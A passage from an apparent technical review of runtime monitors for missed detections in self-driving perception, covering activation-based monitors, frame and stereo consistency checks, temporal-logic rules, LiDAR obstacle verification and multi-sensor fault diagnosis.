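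None of the comparisons includes a monitor that uses only YOLOv8's features and is given the same labels, so it's hard to tell how much DINO adds. This matters because running DINO on every image takes considerable extra computing time, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure.

### KGFP on drawings, paintings and bad weather

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested KGFP on six kinds of image from COCO-O, a collection of images that look visibly different from ordinary photographs. They kept the threshold from COCO because a machine in an unfamiliar setting would have no labels for choosing a new one. The table again gives the share of people found in accepted images.

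| Images | No monitor | KGFP | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of the six | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

In the table published by Zimmermann and colleagues, average person recall in new visual domains is 34.2% on images that KGFP accepted, only about five percentage points higher than without a monitor. YOLOv8 therefore missed almost two thirds of the people in those images. Yet in their conclusion, they claim a recall of 85% both on ordinary images and in new domains. KNN came close to the same 34.2% average without using any labelled misses.

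Images with rain and fog are more relevant to driving than sketches. On these images, KGFP raised recall from 66.1% to 71.4%, a useful gain, though 71.4% is still far below the 84.5% on COCO.

KGFP still ranked the new images fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.803 over the six domains, compared with 0.689 for the best out-of-distribution monitor. The low recall may therefore be partly due to a threshold that no longer suited the images. A stricter threshold would have rejected more of the faulty images, but developers would need labelled images from the new domain to set it.

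### Could the monitors simply be recognising crowds?

If a single missed object makes a frame faulty, frames with many objects are more likely to be faulty. A monitor could then achieve a good AUROC by recognising crowded scenes, without any information about whether the detector erred.

Suppose a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. A frame with n objects then has a probability of 1 − 0.95ⁿ of containing a miss, which is 10% for two objects and 64% for twenty. If half the frames contain two objects and half contain twenty, a monitor that gives crowded frames a higher score has an AUROC of 0.79, which is higher than TRIM's. But among the crowded frames alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same score.

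Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing this explanation. They suspected that crowded surroundings might make a detector fail, so they tested the number of confident boxes alone as a score. When training and test images came from the same dataset, its AUROC was between 0.110 and 0.368. Values so far below 0.5 mean that frames with *few* boxes tended to have a low mAP. Reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.110 into 0.890, so on KITTI with the large backbone, an alarm for frames with few boxes would have beaten the activation-based monitor, which reached 0.846.

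This probably happened because mAP depends on the share of objects found. Missing one of two cars lowers it much more than missing one of twenty, and each miss also shortens the list of boxes. The result shows how well a simple count can do, but it doesn't answer the question for the newer monitors, whose labels mark a frame as faulty after one miss, however many objects the detector found.

In their camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues trained a classifier on simple features of the image and the detector's output, including the number of boxes. Its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.67, while their activation monitor reached 0.77 to 0.84. This suggests that activations contain more information than a rough count. But this study also used mAP labels, and the classifier's low scores on KITTI are hard to reconcile with the 0.890 from Rahman and colleagues' reversed count.

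There are two signs that crowding plays a part in TRIM's results. First, the confidence baseline has a low AUROC, probably because faulty frames contain more objects. Second, Yatbaz and colleagues trained versions of TRIM to predict misses in future frames, and these did almost as well 1.5 seconds ahead (an AUROC of 0.687) as for the current frame (0.692). A street stays crowded for longer than 1.5 seconds, so a monitor that recognised crowds would produce this pattern. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that a detector that kept missing the same object would also produce it.

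KGFP could also have achieved its results by recognizing crowds. The COCO test images contain four people on average, and rejecting images of crowds would raise recall on the rest. But DINO's summary should be enough to distinguish a crowd from a portrait, and the classifiers that used only this summary did much worse than KGFP. KGFP must therefore use more specific information, though this could still be a better estimate of the number of people.

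None of these studies controls for the number of objects in a frame. The researchers already have the ground truth, so they could easily group the test frames by number of objects and calculate the AUROC within each group. They could also use the true number of objects as a score and report its AUROC, which would show how much a monitor gains over perfect counting.

Whether a monitor detects misses or only crowds matters for safety. A monitor that detects only crowds could make a car drive more cautiously in a busy street, but the planner can usually infer that the street is busy from the detector's boxes. The same monitor would raise no alarm if the detector missed the only pedestrian on an otherwise empty road.

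### Why the scores cannot be ranked

As the table shows, KGFP's AUROC of 0.929 and TRIM's AUROC of 0.704 measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that KGFP is a much better monitor.

| Monitor | Detector and data | What makes a frame faulty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Faster R-CNN on KITTI and BDD100K | mAP below a critical value | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, 2024 LiDAR study, middle layer | CenterPoint on nuScenes | An object missed at an IoU limit of 0.7 | 0.933 |
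| LFA | DETR and Faster R-CNN on KITTI and BDD100K | A vehicle or person missed at an IoU limit of 0.5 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| TRIM | CenterPoint on nuScenes | A road user in the corridor ahead without a box within 3 metres | 0.704 |
| KGFP | YOLOv8 on COCO | A person missed at an IoU limit of 0.5 | 0.929 |

The two LiDAR monitors show how much the definition can matter. They come from the same team and use the same type of detector on the same dataset, but the older one has an AUROC of 0.933 and TRIM has 0.704. Some of the difference may arise because TRIM uses compact statistics, while the older monitor receives whole activation maps. The labels also differ, since the older study mentions no corridor and uses an IoU threshold of 0.7, which is strict, particularly for pedestrians. Under such a rule, a frame probably counts as sound only if it contains few objects, and a nearly empty street is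 easy to distinguish from a full one.

Changing the matching rule can also change the score of a single monitor. When Yatbaz and colleagues varied TRIM's matching distance between 1 and 4 metres, a stricter (shorter) distance gave a higher AUROC, but the false-alarm rate at 95% recall stayed about the same. Anyone who looked only at AUROC would think the monitor had improved.

Results for the same method also vary between studies. The monitor that removes weak activations had an AUROC of 0.830 on KITTI with Faster R-CNN in Yatbaz and colleagues' camera study, which counted a frame as faulty if its mAP was below 0.5. Keser and Knoll got an AUROC of 0.772 for it on the same dataset, using their own version of the detector and a label for single misses. This difference of 0.058 is larger than LFA's lead over the best baseline in any of its four tests.

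## Can earlier frames or a second camera reveal a miss?

An object that the detector reported a moment ago should normally still be in its output now. The same applies to two cameras mounted side by side: if the detector finds a car in the right-hand image, it should also find it in the left-hand one. A monitor can therefore look for misses by comparing the detector's boxes between frames or between cameras. It needs neither ground truth nor the detector's activations. (TRIM, by Yatbaz and colleagues, also uses several frames, but it reads their activations, so the detector need not have found the object before.)

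### A pedestrian lost for two frames

Suppose a car is waiting at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road 30 metres ahead at 1.5 metres per second. The camera from the earlier examples takes ten pictures per second, so she moves 5 pixels to the right between frames. The detector finds her in frames 1 to 3, misses her in frames 4 and 5, and finds her again in frame 6. A tracker predicts her position by assuming she keeps walking at the same speed.

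| Frame | Reported position (pixels) | Predicted position (pixels) | Alarm without waiting | Alarm after waiting for her return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | – | No | No |
| 2 | 605 | – | No | No |
| 3 | 610 | 610 | No | No |
| 4 | None | 615 | Yes | No |
| 5 | None | 620 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 625 | 625 | No | Yes, about frames 4 and 5 |

A monitor that doesn't wait for later frames can raise an alarm in frame 4, because no box matches the predicted position. The detector may have missed her, but she may instead have walked behind a van, or the boxes in frames 1 to 3 may have been spurious. When she reappears on the predicted path in frame 6, a miss becomes much more likely, because people in the middle of a road rarely go out of view for just a fifth of a second.

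Waiting therefore makes the alarm more reliable, but by then the detector is already reporting her again. If the detector never finds her again, which is more dangerous, a monitor that waits never raises an alarm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses and five more misses lead to a crash. An alarm at the first miss would leave time to brake.

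### Unmatched tracks and shifted boxes

Ramanagopal and colleagues use both earlier frames and a second camera to find missed cars. Their system collects "hypotheses", places where the detector may have missed a car, and then estimates which are real misses.

To get hypotheses from earlier frames, the system pairs the tracker's predictions with the detector's boxes in the current image. A pair needs an IoU of at least 0.5, and any unpaired prediction becomes a hypothesis.

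The system gets hypotheses from the second camera by moving the boxes from the right-hand image to the left-hand one. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference is called disparity. It equals fb/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the object. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, the disparity is 17 pixels for a car 30 metres away and 50 pixels for one 10 metres away. An algorithm measures disparity by matching small patches of the two images. The system then shifts each right-hand box by the median disparity inside it. If the shifted box matches no box in the left-hand image, it becomes a hypothesis.

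The tracker and the disparity algorithm only look for a patch that resembles one from an earlier frame or the other camera. They don't have to recognise a car in the current image, so they can still work when the detector misses it.

They also produce many false hypotheses. The tracker may keep two tracks for one car, or its box may fit too loosely to match the detector's. Disparity estimates are often wrong for small objects, and something may block the left camera's view of a car that the right camera can see. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (30 in this case), separates the real misses from the rest. For each hypothesis it receives 11 numbers:

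- the position, width, height and confidence of the box;
- the number of detector boxes that overlap it, with their median overlap and median confidence;
- the same three numbers for other tracks or shifted boxes that overlap it.

For hypotheses from earlier frames, the classifier also receives the length of the track, which turned out to matter little. The overlap and confidence of neighbouring tracks mattered most, probably because they help the classifier recognise duplicates.

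Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the tracker and the classifier on 12 sequences from a computer game, whose engine supplies the ground truth. They tested the system on 92 more sequences from the game and then, without retraining, on KITTI. The table gives the average precision for three detectors, of which SSD is the weakest and RRC the strongest.

| Source of hypotheses | Detector | Game, all flagged | Game, classifier | KITTI, all flagged | KITTI, classifier |
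|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier frames | SSD | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Earlier frames | Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Earlier frames | RRC | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Second camera | SSD | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Second camera | Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Second camera | RRC | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

If the monitor flags every hypothesis, average precision is the share of hypotheses that are real misses. On KITTI, about 87% of RRC's hypotheses from earlier frames were real misses, so the classifier had little room to improve average precision. With SSD on the game sequences, fewer than half were real misses, and the classifier helped much more.

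### What share of misses becomes a hypothesis?

These scores cover only the hypotheses. If the detector didn't find a car in any earlier frame or in the other image, the car produces no hypothesis, so it doesn't lower any score in the table. Ramanagopal and colleagues do not report what share of all misses became hypotheses, but two of their other results allow rough estimates.

They added the cars that the system had flagged to each detector's output on KITTI and recalculated the F1 score, which rose from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC. If nearly all the added boxes were correct, the system recovered about 11% of SSD's misses, 4% of Faster R-CNN's and 20% of RRC's. If many were wrong, it must have recovered more misses to produce the same gains, so these figures are lower limits.

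The other estimate comes from comparing the two sources of hypotheses. With RRC on KITTI, the system flagged 1,335 errors from earlier frames and 1,509 from the second camera, but only 493 were the same. Earlier frames revealed about a third of the errors that the second camera revealed. The detector had found those cars in the second camera's image, which has almost the same viewpoint, so they were probably easier to detect than the average missed car. Earlier frames may therefore reveal an even smaller share of all misses. The estimate is rough because some of the flagged errors were false alarms, but it does show that the two sources complement each other.

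*False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (Maag, 2021) tested a similar idea on networks that outline objects instead of boxing them. When a track has a gap or ends suddenly, the method copies the object's last outline to the position predicted from its earlier path, for at most ten frames (one second). On KITTI, the network Mask R-CNN produced 19,239 outlines without a confidence threshold, and the method added 11,787. Yet the number of times an object switched between found and missed fell only from 189 to 186, and from 379 to 352 with a weaker network, YOLACT. The additions therefore closed very few gaps completely, although there were few to close because the networks kept even their least confident outlines.

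Most of the outlines were false (20,337 of 31,026 for Mask R-CNN), so Maag trained a classifier to remove them. Compared with an ordinary confidence threshold, the complete method raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 91.2% to 92.4% for Mask R-CNN and from 78.6% to 81.4% for YOLACT. Some of this gain probably came from better filtering of the networks' own outlines.

### Rules against flickering objects

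Developers can also write consistency checks by hand. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the assertions that programmers use to check that a program works as intended. A model assertion is a short function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score above zero if something looks wrong.

One of their rules is for objects that flicker in and out of a video. The developer supplies a time limit T and a way to recognise the same object in successive frames. Each object may appear or disappear only once within T seconds. If T is one second, the pedestrian in the example breaks the rule in frame 6, when she reappears after disappearing in frame 4.

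Kang and colleagues applied the flicker rule to SSD's output on night-time video from a traffic camera and checked 50 alarms by hand. The detector had made an error in 48, and the other two came from mistakes in linking the boxes between frames. For a related rule about objects that appear only briefly, 44 alarms were detector errors and six were linking mistakes. The flicker rule also caught errors on cars that the detector reported with high confidence just before and after the gap. A monitor based on confidence would probably overlook these errors.

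The 96% precision counts both misses and spurious detections as errors, so the share of alarms that revealed misses may be lower. A flickering box may belong to a real car that the detector sometimes misses, or it may be a spurious box that the detector sometimes reports. Kang and colleagues do not report recall, so it is unclear how many misses broke the rule.

The rule also needs a high frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use it on nuScenes because that dataset has only two frames per second, and a pedestrian could easily pass behind something between frames.

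### A rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how things change over time, such as "whenever the brake light comes on, the car slows down within two seconds". Ordinary versions describe a fixed set of signals, but the number of boxes a detector outputs changes from frame to frame. Timed quality temporal logic adds statements about every object in a frame and comparisons between objects in different frames.

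Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks such rules while the system runs. One rule requires that every object which the detector reports with high confidence, and which is well away from the edges of the image, was also present in the previous frame. In slightly simplified notation:

∀ id₁: [P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ M(id₁)] ⇒ Prev ∃ id₂: [id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7]

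Here ∀ means "for every object", ∃ "there is an object", ∧ "and", and ⇒ "implies". P is the confidence score, M(id₁) means the box is clear of the edges, and Prev refers to the previous frame. A tracker assigns the identities.

The pedestrian doesn't break this rule in frames 4 and 5, because the rule checks only objects on the current list and she isn't on it. She breaks it in frame 6, when she is on the current list but was not on the previous one. She also breaks it in frame 1 if the detector had not reported her before, since she first appears in the middle of the image. That alarm could reveal that the detector had missed her in earlier frames, but it would be false if she had just stepped out from behind a van.

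To raise an alarm in frame 4, the rule has to start from the previous list:

Prev ∀ id₁: [P(id₁) > 0.8 ∧ M(id₁)] ⇒ Next ∃ id₂: [id₂ = id₁ ∧ P(id₂) > 0.7]

A second rule in *PerceMon*, for badly placed boxes, requires at least 30% of an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame. At 30 metres the pedestrian's box is about 20 pixels wide, so a sideways jump of more than 14 pixels would break the rule.

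Balakrishnan and colleagues tested both rules in a driving simulator, in scenes with a cyclist on a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian. They report only computing times, not how many misses the rules catch. With ten objects in view, the first rule took 0.54 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for a vehicle.

Later work extends these languages and applies them in new settings. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) adds 3D boxes and point clouds, and shows how to express a missed object as a broken rule. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, and checked 60 rules during two hours of real driving. This is good evidence that the checks can run fast enough for a moving vehicle, but not that they catch misses.

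Two other approaches do not rely on the detector's list of objects. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) trains a network to estimate directly from images how well a scene satisfies a rule, with a statistical guarantee that held on driving data from Waymo. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write rules about embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network summarises its input. They tested these rules on robots that handle objects, so it is uncertain how well the rules would work for missed pedestrians. Either monitor could in principle react to a pedestrian the detector never reported, but its own network could also miss that pedestrian.

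### Objects that the detector has never found

An object that the detector has never reported has no track, so its absence doesn't violate any consistency rule. Maag left such objects out of her evaluation, along with the frames before the network first found an object. The excluded objects made up as much as 2.19% of all labelled objects, detected or missed, for Mask R-CNN and 17.62% for YOLACT. These shares would be larger with an ordinary confidence threshold.

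A second camera can reveal a miss if the detector finds the object in that camera's image. But two cameras close together have nearly the same view, so a van that hides a pedestrian from one usually hides her from the other, and the detector may make the same mistake in both images. Cameras further apart are more useful. *DCHM* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection with several cameras, describes how other views can recover people the detector missed in one view, though a single car cannot view a street from such different positions at once.

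### Long misses look like departures

If the detector stops reporting an object, the tracker has to decide how long to keep predicting it. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from KITTI. A LiDAR detector lost a car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black paint absorbed the laser light. Before that, the tracker was 99.9% certain that the car existed. If the detector misses a real car 5% of the time and each miss is independent of the last, the probability that the car still exists after k misses is

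0.05ᵏ × 0.999 / (0.05ᵏ × 0.999 + 0.001)

This comes to 98% after one miss, 71% after two and 11% after three. The tracker would soon drop the car, and a monitor that relies on it would stop raising alarms.

But misses usually come in runs, so Motro and Ghosh model an undetected object as likely to stay undetected for a while. With this assumption, the probability after three misses is 87.5%. A monitor based on this tracker would raise more false alarms, though, because the tracker would also keep predicting cars that have really left.

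This choice matters because long misses do the most harm, as in the earlier braking example. In simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions depended much more on how long the periods without detection lasted than on the overall frequency of detection. A monitor that works only for gaps of a few frames catches the misses that a tracker could already bridge.

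### False alarms from tracker errors

A track can drift from a pedestrian to a lamp post, or switch from one person to another when they cross. The track then predicts a pedestrian in the wrong place, and the monitor raises a false alarm when the detector reports none there. Ramanagopal and colleagues name crowded scenes and mostly hidden objects as particular problems.

A monitor could check the tracker before relying on it. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a test that gathers evidence of a tracking failure frame by frame while limiting the rate of false alerts. That rate stayed low with two families of trackers on four sets of videos. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) compares how often an object is detected with how often the tracker expects it to be. If detections stay below the expected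 rate, the detector may be missing more than usual, even when any single frame is weak evidence of this.

### Finding training data after the drive

Consistency checks are easier to use on recorded data, because later frames are already available and a false alarm wastes only a little of a labeller's time. The checks can also show where a detector has trouble. When Ramanagopal and colleagues mapped the errors they had found in recordings from Oxford, several junctions had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar.

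Developers can use the gaps to retrain the detector. In the example, a program could fill in the pedestrian's boxes in frames 4 and 5 from her positions in frames 3 and 6. Kang and colleagues retrained SSD with such corrections on 1,000 frames of traffic-camera video, 750 of which broke the flicker rule. SSD's mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. Some of this gain may have come from training on footage from the same camera.

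Corrected labels can also do harm if they are incomplete. Training normally treats every unlabelled part of an image as background, so if the check finds one missed car and overlooks another, retraining teaches the detector to ignore the second. Ramanagopal and colleagues left this problem to future work. *Unsupervised Multi-agent and Single-agent Perception from Cooperative Views* (2026) describes a way to add labels for objects that can be found only by combining the views of several vehicles or other agents.

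Similar checks can find objects that human labellers missed. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called Fixy, which looks for objects that a detector reports consistently over time but that have no human label. Fixy learns which sizes and speeds are plausible from existing labels instead of relying on hand-written limits. In one 15-second scene, it found 18 of the 24 objects that the labellers had missed entirely. On a public driving dataset from Lyft, 69% of its ten highest-ranked candidates were correct, compared with 32% to 39% for a hand-written consistency rule. One object it found was a motorcycle, close to the vehicle and visible for less than a second, that an earlier audit had also missed.

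### Raising an alarm during the drive

During the drive, the monitor has to act without seeing later frames. Computing time is a small obstacle. Computing Ramanagopal and colleagues' features and running their classifier took 5 milliseconds per frame, not counting the tracker and the disparity algorithm. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly evaluated their assertions in real-time systems.

The benefit also depends on whether the planner already uses the tracker's predictions. If it does, it needs no alarm in frames 4 and 5. The alarm becomes useful when the miss continues, because the planner can slow the car before the tracker drops her. The alarm comes too late for a car that pulls out of a driveway undetected. Ramanagopal and colleagues point out that if the detector first finds that car ten frames later, the collision may already have happened.

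## Can a second sensor or an independent algorithm reveal a miss?

Comparing detections across frames or cameras can reveal a miss only if the detector found the object in at least one of them. A check that uses independent measurements of the road doesn't have this limit. If a laser scanner finds something solid in the car's path and none of the detector's boxes covers it, the detector has probably missed an object, which could be of any kind.

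### Why the check can ignore the class

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, first work out what a car needs to know to avoid a collision. The car has to stay out of the total area that obstacles occupy, so it doesn't need to know whether an obstacle is a truck, a pedestrian or a sofa. An obstacle's height matters only if the car could pass underneath. The car also doesn't need to detect a van completely hidden behind a wall, because avoiding the wall also avoids the van. It needs the distance to each obstacle and the line on the road that it must not cross.

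Underestimating the distance to an obstacle delays the car, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so Bansal and colleagues limit only overestimates, to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance. For the pedestrian 30 metres away in the earlier examples, the allowance is 1.6 metres. If the lower edge of her box is 5 pixels too high, her estimated distance is 33 metres and she counts as undetected, but a box with its lower edge 5 pixels too low puts her at 27 metres and passes, even though the two boxes have nearly the same IoU.

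A check of this kind could also have measured the trailer at Williston, whose side was a large solid surface across the road.

### Separating obstacles from the road

Bansal and colleagues find obstacles with Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that contains no neural network. A rotating LiDAR has a stack of lasers that point down at different angles, so it measures a column of points at each step of its rotation. The algorithm works up each column from the lowest point, which it treats as road. At each further point, it calculates the angle at which the line from the previous point rises. If this angle changes by more than a threshold, here 10°, the algorithm classifies that point and all the points above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

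Suppose the LiDAR is 2.18 metres above a flat road and a pedestrian is 30 metres away. One beam hits the road at 28 metres. The next would reach the road at 31 metres, but it hits her ankle first, 7 centimetres above the ground. The line between these two points slopes upward at only 2°, so the algorithm still treats the ankle as road. The third beam hits her leg at a height of 30 centimetres. The line from the second point to the third is vertical, 88° steeper than the previous line, so the algorithm marks an obstacle.

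Bansal and colleagues prove exactly when this works. A laser at height H that points down by an angle ξ passes over a point at distance D at the height

H(D) = H − D · tan ξ

An upright obstacle on flat ground is detected at distance D if, and only if, one of two things is true:

- at least two beams in a column hit it;
- one beam hits it, and the line from the last road point to that beam's point is steeper than the threshold.

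Developers can therefore calculate in advance how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to find it at each distance. For the main LiDAR on Waymo's cars, this height was below half a metre throughout its 75-metre range. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to leaning surfaces, objects with a gap beneath them, changes of slope and small measurement errors.

The proof depends on three conditions:

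1. Every beam that hits something solid within range returns a measurable signal from the first thing it hits. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can break this condition, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
2. The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. Waymo's LiDAR takes a measurement every 0.136°, so an object 75 metres away must be about 18 centimetres wide.
3. At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. On Waymo's cars, the nearest such point is 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need other sensors lower on the car.

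The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The algorithm then groups the points and filters out noise, and this filtering could delete the few points on a small obstacle.

### The test on Waymo recordings

Bansal and colleagues ran the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen scenes from Waymo's public dataset, all in clear weather. They counted an obstacle as found if the detections covered at least 75% of its width as seen from the car, within the distance allowance.

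| Step | Labelled objects |
|---|---|
| All vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| Beyond the nearest point where a beam hits the road | 93,030 |
| Could collide with the car before it stops | 7,565 |
| Found, according to the automatic comparison | 7,402 |
| Left for inspection by eye | 163 |

In 153 of the 163 remaining cases, the researchers judged that the algorithm had found the obstacle but the human-drawn box was too large or out of place. The other ten cases were successive frames of one vehicle, and the algorithm had split that vehicle into two boxes, so no misses remained.

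The result fits the proof, but the 7,565 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. The same car appears in many frames, so the successes are not independent, and the researchers knew which algorithm they were judging when they inspected the doubtful cases. If each scene counts as one trial, finding no misses in 16 scenes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with misses in up to 17% of scenes. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because an algorithm could avoid every miss by marking the whole road as an obstacle.

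### Braking for an unreported obstacle

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, connect the check to the brakes. Ordinary self-driving software, in this case Baidu's Apollo 5.0, drives the car, and a separate safety layer runs the following procedure whenever either list of objects changes:

1. Take each obstacle that Depth Clustering has found, and check whether the boxes from the main detector cover it. If they do, go on to the next obstacle.
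2. If they don't, work out every position the obstacle could reach before the car can stop, given its present speed and greatest possible acceleration.
3. If any of these positions overlaps the car's planned path at the same moment, brake hard.

The safety layer does not plan its own route. If the main detector later reports the obstacle, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example that hitting a deer may be better than swerving into other traffic. The procedure checks only the obstacles that Depth Clustering finds, so it raises no alarm when the main detector reports a nonexistent car.

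The guarantee holds only below a certain speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which the algorithm is certain to find the obstacle. If that distance, less a safety margin, is D, the car's deceleration is a and the computing delay is L, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For the simulated car, Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, with a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 seconds. These values imply that D is only about 21 metres, although the LiDAR has a range of 100 metres. The simulated LiDAR had 32 lasers instead of Waymo's 64, and it had to detect the back of a saloon car, a surface 0.75 metres high. The guaranteed distance therefore depends heavily on how closely the beams are spaced. The assumed delay is also optimistic, because the slowest computing times measured for the two parts of the safety layer add up to 0.048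 seconds, which would reduce the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

In the simulation, a car drove towards a stationary vehicle at one of eight speeds from one of ten distances. The researchers deleted the vehicle from the main detector's output and compared the results with those of a car that braked from the first moment. They ran each combination ten times with each of three versions of the system, for a total of 2,400 runs. At the three speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as with immediate braking. Some collisions were still unavoidable, because the car needs 15 metres to stop at 15 m/s and some runs started only 10 metres away. Above the limit, the car with the safety layer collided more often than the one that braked immediately, though it still stopped in time in some runs.

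The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a pedestrian who runs into the road. Bad weather also lowers the speed up to which it holds. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze reduces a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated LiDAR would then have a range of 10 metres in haze, enough for about 44 km/h, and 1 metre in dense fog, where its beams would not reach the road and no speed would be safe. The rule probably exaggerates the loss, because it ignores the spreading of the light, which is the main reason the light weakens in clear air.

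*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) describes the same kind of check for an air taxi, which knows its own position and that of its landing target. The safety layer compares the distance the LiDAR measures with the expected distance to the target to tell whether something is on it. If the target is still out of range, any laser return must come from an obstacle.

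### Shadows in the point cloud

A solid object also blocks the laser from reaching the road behind it, which leaves an area without points. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) uses these "3D shadows" to find objects that a LiDAR detector has missed. The monitor searches the point cloud for shadows and locates the obstacle that caused each one. If the detector reports nothing at the obstacle's location, it has probably missed an object.

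Shadows can also reveal a spurious detection. If the detector reports a car but the laser has measured the road directly behind the reported position, the car is probably not there. Most of the other monitors discussed so far suit only one of the two errors.

The length of a shadow depends on the object's height. With a LiDAR at height H and an object of height h at distance D, the shadow on a flat road has the length

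D · h / (H − h)

For an object 30 metres away and a LiDAR at 2.18 metres, the formula gives the following lengths:

| Object | Height | Length of shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.7 m | 106 m |
| Small child | 1.0 m | 25 m |
| Box | 0.5 m | 9 m |
| Plank | 0.1 m | 1.4 m |

In the earlier example, neighbouring beams hit the road about 3 metres apart at this distance, so the plank's shadow could fall between two of them and leave no gap.

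Shadows might also help with objects that return almost no laser light, such as the black car in the rain described earlier, because these objects still block the beams. But a dip in the road can produce a similar gap, as can a puddle that reflects the light away from the sensor. Hau and Demetriou report high accuracy in matching shadows to objects and precise estimates of an obstacle's distance. These results don't measure how often puddles and dips would cause false alarms on ordinary roads.

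### Two sources, then three

Suppose the LiDAR check reports an obstacle 30 metres ahead and the camera detector reports nothing. Either the camera detector has missed a pedestrian or the LiDAR check has invented one, and the comparison fits both explanations equally well. A third source, such as a radar, can settle the question if at most one of the three is wrong:

| Which source is wrong | Camera and LiDAR | Camera and radar | LiDAR and radar |
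|---|---|---|---|
| None | Match | Match | Match |
| Camera | Differ | Differ | Match |
| LiDAR | Differ | Match | Differ |
| Radar | Match | Differ | Differ |

Every row has a different pattern, so the pattern identifies the faulty source. Any two of the three comparisons would be enough.

The method fails if two sources are wrong. If the camera and the LiDAR both miss the pedestrian and only the radar detects it, the outputs look the same as if the radar were faulty, so a majority vote would discard the only correct report. Two wrong sources always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an object is there.

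Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, give a general form of this rule. They draw a "diagnostic graph", which links each comparison to the faults that could make it fail. A system is κ-diagnosable if the results always identify the faults correctly as long as there are no more than κ of them. With N possible faults and comparisons that each involve two, the following conditions are sufficient:

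- κ is at most (N − 1)/2;
- every possible fault takes part in at least κ comparisons;
- every sufficiently large group of possible faults shares comparisons with enough faults outside the group.

The first condition gives κ = 0 for two sources, 1 for three and 2 for five. The comparisons must also be reliable, meaning that each passes when both sources are right and fails when exactly one is wrong. It may do either when both are wrong.

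### Eighteen comparisons in Apollo

Antonante and colleagues tested the idea on version 7 of Apollo in a driving simulator. They compared four lists of obstacles, from the camera, the LiDAR, the radar and the program that fuses all three. For each of the six pairs of lists, they ran three tests inside the area that both sources cover:

- Do the two lists contain the same number of obstacles? If not, one of them has a miss or a spurious detection.
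- Are matched obstacles less than 2.5 metres apart?
- Do matched obstacles have the same class?

Comparing only the number of objects can hide a miss. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian and reports a nonexistent car elsewhere, the count is still correct. The position test would usually catch this error because it would pair the pedestrian in one list with a distant car in the other, but it would label the error as a badly placed obstacle. The first test also uses a single label, "misdetection", for misses and spurious detections.

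The researchers compared several ways of using the 18 results to find faults in ten scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. The table separates identifying which faults are present from detecting whether there is any fault.

| Method | Accuracy in identifying faults | Accuracy in detecting that there is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable combination of faults, learned from examples | 93.3% | 76.7% |
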